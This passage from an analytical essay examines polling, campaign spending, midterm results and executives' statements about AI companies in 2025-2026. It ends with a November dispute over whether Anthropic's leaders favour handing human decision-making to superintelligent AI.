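Perhaps 110 of a company's 325 raters belonged to each party. If individual ratings typically lay 20 points from the average on a 100-point scale, which is a guess, the margin of error for a partisan gap would be

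1.96 × 20 × √(2 / 110) = 5.3 points,

and about 7.5 points for a change in the gap between two years. OpenAI's 11-point change is larger than that. Anthropic's true gap could be anywhere from about −4 to 6 points.

Only people who said they were familiar with a company could rate it. This kept respondents from guessing about companies they did not know, but it also makes Anthropic's high rank less impressive. Fewer than half of voters had heard of Anthropic in March 2026, and those who rated it probably follow technology or politics closely.

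The Washington Times (2026) misread the reputation gap when it wrote that Democrats now had "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. The gap was a 12-point difference between two averages, which can't show that. In the same project, 35 percent of Democrats and 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

### Courting the president

One explanation for the shift is that the executives courted Donald Trump. Altman had once called him "unfit to be president". In January 2025 he wrote that watching Trump more carefully had changed his perspective, as Shultz (2026), in *OpenAI, Meta Float Post-Midterm PR Strategy*, recalls. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural committee, and Brockman gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports him, according to Seetharaman (2026), in *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data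 centers*. (A super PAC is a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.)

Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, told Axios that every AI firm in the ranking except Anthropic had "shifted to the right".

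The explanation fits, but the evidence for it is thin and comes from only one company, Anthropic. Trump gave his order at the end of February and Harris finished interviewing on 3 March, so most raters had probably answered before they could have heard of it. Anthropic was also new to the ranking in 2026, so nobody knows whether its gap used to be wider.

Democrats had other reasons to turn against the industry. Harris names job losses, environmental damage and concentrated wealth, and Axios adds that young people, who lean Democratic, fear for entry-level jobs. In the poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages. Trump also promoted AI, so many Democrats might have grown suspicious of it even if Altman had stayed away from the inauguration, just as they lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI once Trump took office.

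### A loaded question in contested districts

In July 2026 Navigator Research, which provides polling and messaging advice to progressive campaigners, surveyed competitive congressional districts. Twenty-three percent of respondents viewed AI companies favourably and 65 percent unfavourably, including 35 percent who viewed them very unfavourably. Navigator's national survey in October found opinion of AI itself evenly split. The surveys differ in date and population, but the size of the gap suggests that many people view AI more favourably than the companies selling it.

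In the same survey, 65 percent agreed that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products" and use the money to "manipulate politics" at everyone else's expense, while 22 percent preferred a more positive statement.

The question combines at least four accusations: that the executives are corrupt, that their products do harm, that the products are addictive, and that the profits buy political influence. A voter who believes only the last has no way to say so. The bookkeeper from the earlier examples, who finds her chatbot useful and its maker ruthless, would probably agree with the statement while rejecting half of it. Campaigners test sentences like this to find out which attacks work, and the result is useful for that, but it is poor evidence that two-thirds of these voters would have called the executives corrupt in their own words.

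Navigator asked a more neutral question in April. It showed a national sample a list of industries and let people pick up to three that they thought had too much influence over American politics. Thirty-four percent picked technology and AI companies, and 40 percent picked oil and gas.

### Executives' own words in Congress

Politicians took several of their attack lines from the executives themselves. In October 2025 the minority staff of the Senate committee responsible for labour, led by the left-wing independent Bernie Sanders, published a report claiming that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. It cited Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs. Sanders made proposals that Amodei had not, including a 32-hour working week and a tax on robots. The 100 million figure is weak because the staff got it by asking ChatGPT how much of each occupation's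 work machines could do.

In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national halt to building data centres. He quoted Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots "will replace all jobs", which Musk had meant as good news. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned the proposal into a bill.

In November 2025, Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who had questioned Altman in 2023, and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies report job losses caused by AI to the Department of Labor. Hawley said when announcing it that "experts project" AI could drive unemployment up to 10 to 20 percent in five years, the same range Amodei had given Axios that May.

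Sanders kept the executives' names because he was arguing that even the men who own the technology admit what it will do. Hawley left the name out, so a listener who distrusts AI companies would not have known that the head of one had made the forecast. In the experiments' terms, Hawley passed on the message without its source. Amodei may therefore have influenced many people who had never heard of him. But both senators had attacked large technology companies for years, and they may simply have picked the quotations that suited them.

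### The charge of hypocrisy

Executives who warn about AI also face questions about why they resist regulation. In August 2026, after AI companies warned of cyberattacks, the consumer group Public Citizen accused them of "staggering and disgusting" hypocrisy because the industry had blocked regulation (Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026)).

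Critics could point to Altman's own testimony. In 2023 he asked senators for a licensing agency. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company releases a model would be "disastrous". In his defence, he said he still wanted regulation, but through a single "light touch" federal framework instead of 50 sets of state rules. That position is reasonable for a company that sells the same product in every state, though it would be more convincing if Congress had been about to pass a federal law. Until Congress passes one, defeating state bills leaves companies with hardly any rules.

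Anthropic has a better answer to the charge, because it opposed a plan in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years, endorsed a California safety law in September 2025 and put money into electing candidates who favour regulation. But in 2024 it asked California to soften an earlier safety bill before giving the bill lukewarm support. Its critics in the industry accuse it of the opposite, attempting regulatory capture.

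### What the campaign money bought

The industry's disagreement over regulation became a contest between campaign groups. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, formed in 2025 to fight state regulation and elect candidates friendly to AI. It raised more than $100 million that year from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and others (Tech Policy Press, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2025). Two former members of Congress ran the opposing network, Public First, which Anthropic has backed. As of December 2025, the two networks planned to spend at least $150 million combined (Punchbowl News).

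Much of the early money went into one primary, in which Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept analysis of official records, which found that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores. He lost in June. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which may be true, but he had reason to say so after losing. With so much money on both sides, his defeat does not show what voters thought of his bill.

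Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million and still held $34 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an article in The Intercept, describes AI super PACs changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. The groups may have concluded that a candidate in a close race would gain little from their open support.

The day after the vote, White (2026) combined the results for cryptocurrency and AI groups in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The side they backed had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by then. The table shows the races on her list with the most AI money.

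| Race | AI groups' spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, $612,000 against her later | Don Davis (Democrat) |
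| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Troy Jackson (Democrat) |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |

White's headline total of $250 million makes AI money look more important in these contests than it was. AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that came from cryptocurrency groups trying to defeat Sherrod Brown, a former Democratic senator, in Ohio. By White's race-by-race figures, AI groups spent only about $7 million on losing candidates.

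Not all of that money came from opponents of regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But the money for Marques in Alabama came from Public First itself. Its network did better in Colorado, where it had opposed Evans.

The groups had mostly backed Republicans in the close races, and Republicans lost close races nearly everywhere that night, so the losses don't show that AI money hurt a candidate. White also points out that most of the contests the two industries entered were for safe seats, so their groups can advertise a high success rate despite having lost most of the races where spending could have affected the result.

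### Data centres on the ballot

Voters were clearer about data centres. Seetharaman cites a count by the election reference site Ballotpedia in which 40 of 41 ballot measures on the subject went against data centres. Democrats who had promised to pause permits for new data centres and tighten construction rules won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio from the Republicans. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate moratorium. In Ohio's Senate race, Brown defeated the incumbent, Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers".

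In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, Newton (2026) interprets these victories as a mandate to rein in the industry, but also writes that voters in exit polls were angry about petrol and grocery prices, the conflict with Iran, and corruption. Hinojosa and Brown would have benefited from that anger whatever they said about data centres. Transformer, the AI newsletter, concluded that the issue did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and the ballot measures themselves.

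The ballot measures avoid that problem because people voted on data centres and nothing else. They took place mainly where somebody already objected enough to demand a vote, so the result of 40 out of 41 is weak evidence about towns where nobody did. Even so, most people in Annenberg's national survey that summer opposed a data centre in their area. The votes limit what Altman can build, but they do not show what voters think of him.

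### What the executives said afterwards

Two days before the election, Axios described how OpenAI was preparing for what it expected to be a harsher Washington. On 4 November Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, published an essay calling AI "the number-one issue of the 2028 presidential election" and proposing a new social contract like Franklin Roosevelt's in the 1930s (Lehane (2026), in *Special Edition*). Voters had just ranked several other issues higher, though he may turn out to be right about 2028.

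The same day, executives of OpenAI and Meta gave live interviews at a *Wall Street Journal* conference in Napa, California. Asked about the candidates who had won on promises to stop data centres, Brockman said OpenAI had to "do a better job of really communicating to people" about the centres' benefits. He compared a data centre to the sugar beet factory near his childhood home in North Dakota. He said the factory smelled "incredibly bad" but had created many jobs. He also mentioned free school lunches that OpenAI was sponsoring in Georgia.

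Shultz, who is openly hostile to the industry, found this condescending. He thought Brockman was treating a political defeat as a failure to explain things to slow learners. That reading is harsh, since Brockman had admitted that a factory can be unpleasant to live beside. Shultz also objected to Brockman's talk in the same interview of "death becoming a choice" and of real progress on curing diseases within 12 to 18 months. This complaint is harder to dismiss, because focus groups that summer had not believed much more modest claims about health, and such promises did not address residents' worries about their electricity bills.

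Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, said opposition to data centres was a big reason, among several, for the Democrats' victory, according to a report by Kim (2026) for the South Korean news site iNews24. She expected new projects in the United States to become very difficult, and said Meta was looking at other countries. She thought expanding existing sites would be easier because the people living near them had seen the benefits.

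Meta's president said that a governor-elect who had campaigned on data centres had contacted her the night before, asking to meet after the inauguration to avoid losing investment and jobs. Zimmermann (2026), in *Meta president says governor-elect asked to meet about data centers*, notes that she did not name the governor-elect. If the story is accurate, at least one winner was less opposed to data centres than voters may have assumed. But it comes from an executive who benefits if other politicians believe that the opposition is insincere.

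After the interviews, OpenAI promised on 5 November to stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials when it discusses new sites, and to show residents its construction plans and the expected effects on traffic, noise and lighting. The company had worked on these policies since August, so they were not simply a reaction to the midterm results. Lehane said a site in southern Ohio would bring 2,500 long-term jobs paying $80,000 a year on average. OpenAI's finance chief said the expansion would go ahead (Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026)).

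The promise about secrecy may help OpenAI more than Brockman's plan to communicate better. Residents who can read the plans have less need to trust the company, and a council that hasn't signed a secrecy agreement can tell them what it knows. OpenAI will still withhold proprietary information, and it has no legal obligation to keep the promise.

### The November dispute over "free will"

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that rival executives objected to "a common view inside Anthropic" that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI systems once those systems make better decisions than people. Her sources for what Anthropic's staff believed were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited a slide several years old, revealed in a lawsuit,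 that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

The rivals had spoken publicly without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said earlier in the month that he wanted people to have "agency over the future". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

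Amodei replied on X the same day. He denied wanting people to "surrender human free will" to AI and called it "absurd to suggest that I do" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'* (Nash, 2026) quotes the post at length. Amodei compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised better and faster decisions, and called it "a terrible idea" even if that promise were true. He distinguished government by AI from using AI for particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He wrote that his views on those tasks were mixed and no different from other companies'.

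The claim he denied was stronger than most of what Axios had reported. The article described a view that people should give up "some decision-making power", and said critics feared this would lead to forfeiting free will. Its headline described AI leaders as clashing over "surrendering human free will". As with the "white-collar bloodbath" of 2025, the most widely repeated phrase came from Axios, not Amodei.

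The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic's chief did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, four of which Mills had listed.

| Date | What Amodei said | Does it fit his reply? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | In one possible future economy, AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans" | Poorly, because deciding people's incomes is close to governing |
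| November 2024 | AI systems will lead research projects, and "they'll be ordering humans" around | Partly, because the AI supervises people, but only at work |
| February 2026 | In "life-critical, safety-critical cases", people will want to turn decisions over to AI | Yes, if he meant particular tasks |
| February 2026 | Fully autonomous weapons may eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if enemies use them first | Yes, though few tasks are graver |

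The 2024 essay is the hardest to reconcile with the reply, but even there Amodei was only describing a possibility, and his essays constantly return to democracy. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse than a machine. His denial therefore seems accurate as a statement of what he wants. But his claim that nobody who had read him carefully "could reasonably conclude" anything else is too strong, because a careful reader of the passage about the economy could well wonder whether people or machines would be in charge.

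Axios had also described a view as common among Anthropic's employees, but neither the spokesperson's denial nor the long passages that Nash quotes address whether employees hold it.

Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He wrote that they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Wang's position was less simple than his slogan. Three days before the Axios article, he had said it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a vastly superior AI. All of them were competing for customers. Anthropic had sold shares to the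 public for the first time the week before, and its share price fell below the offer price on the day of the dispute.

Some AI leaders privately told Axios that they feared talk of handing over decisions would feed the political backlash. That week Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told an Axios interviewer, without mentioning Amodei, that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Pew finished interviews for its November survey on trust in technology leaders two days before the story appeared, so the survey cannot show whether the dispute changed opinions of those leaders.
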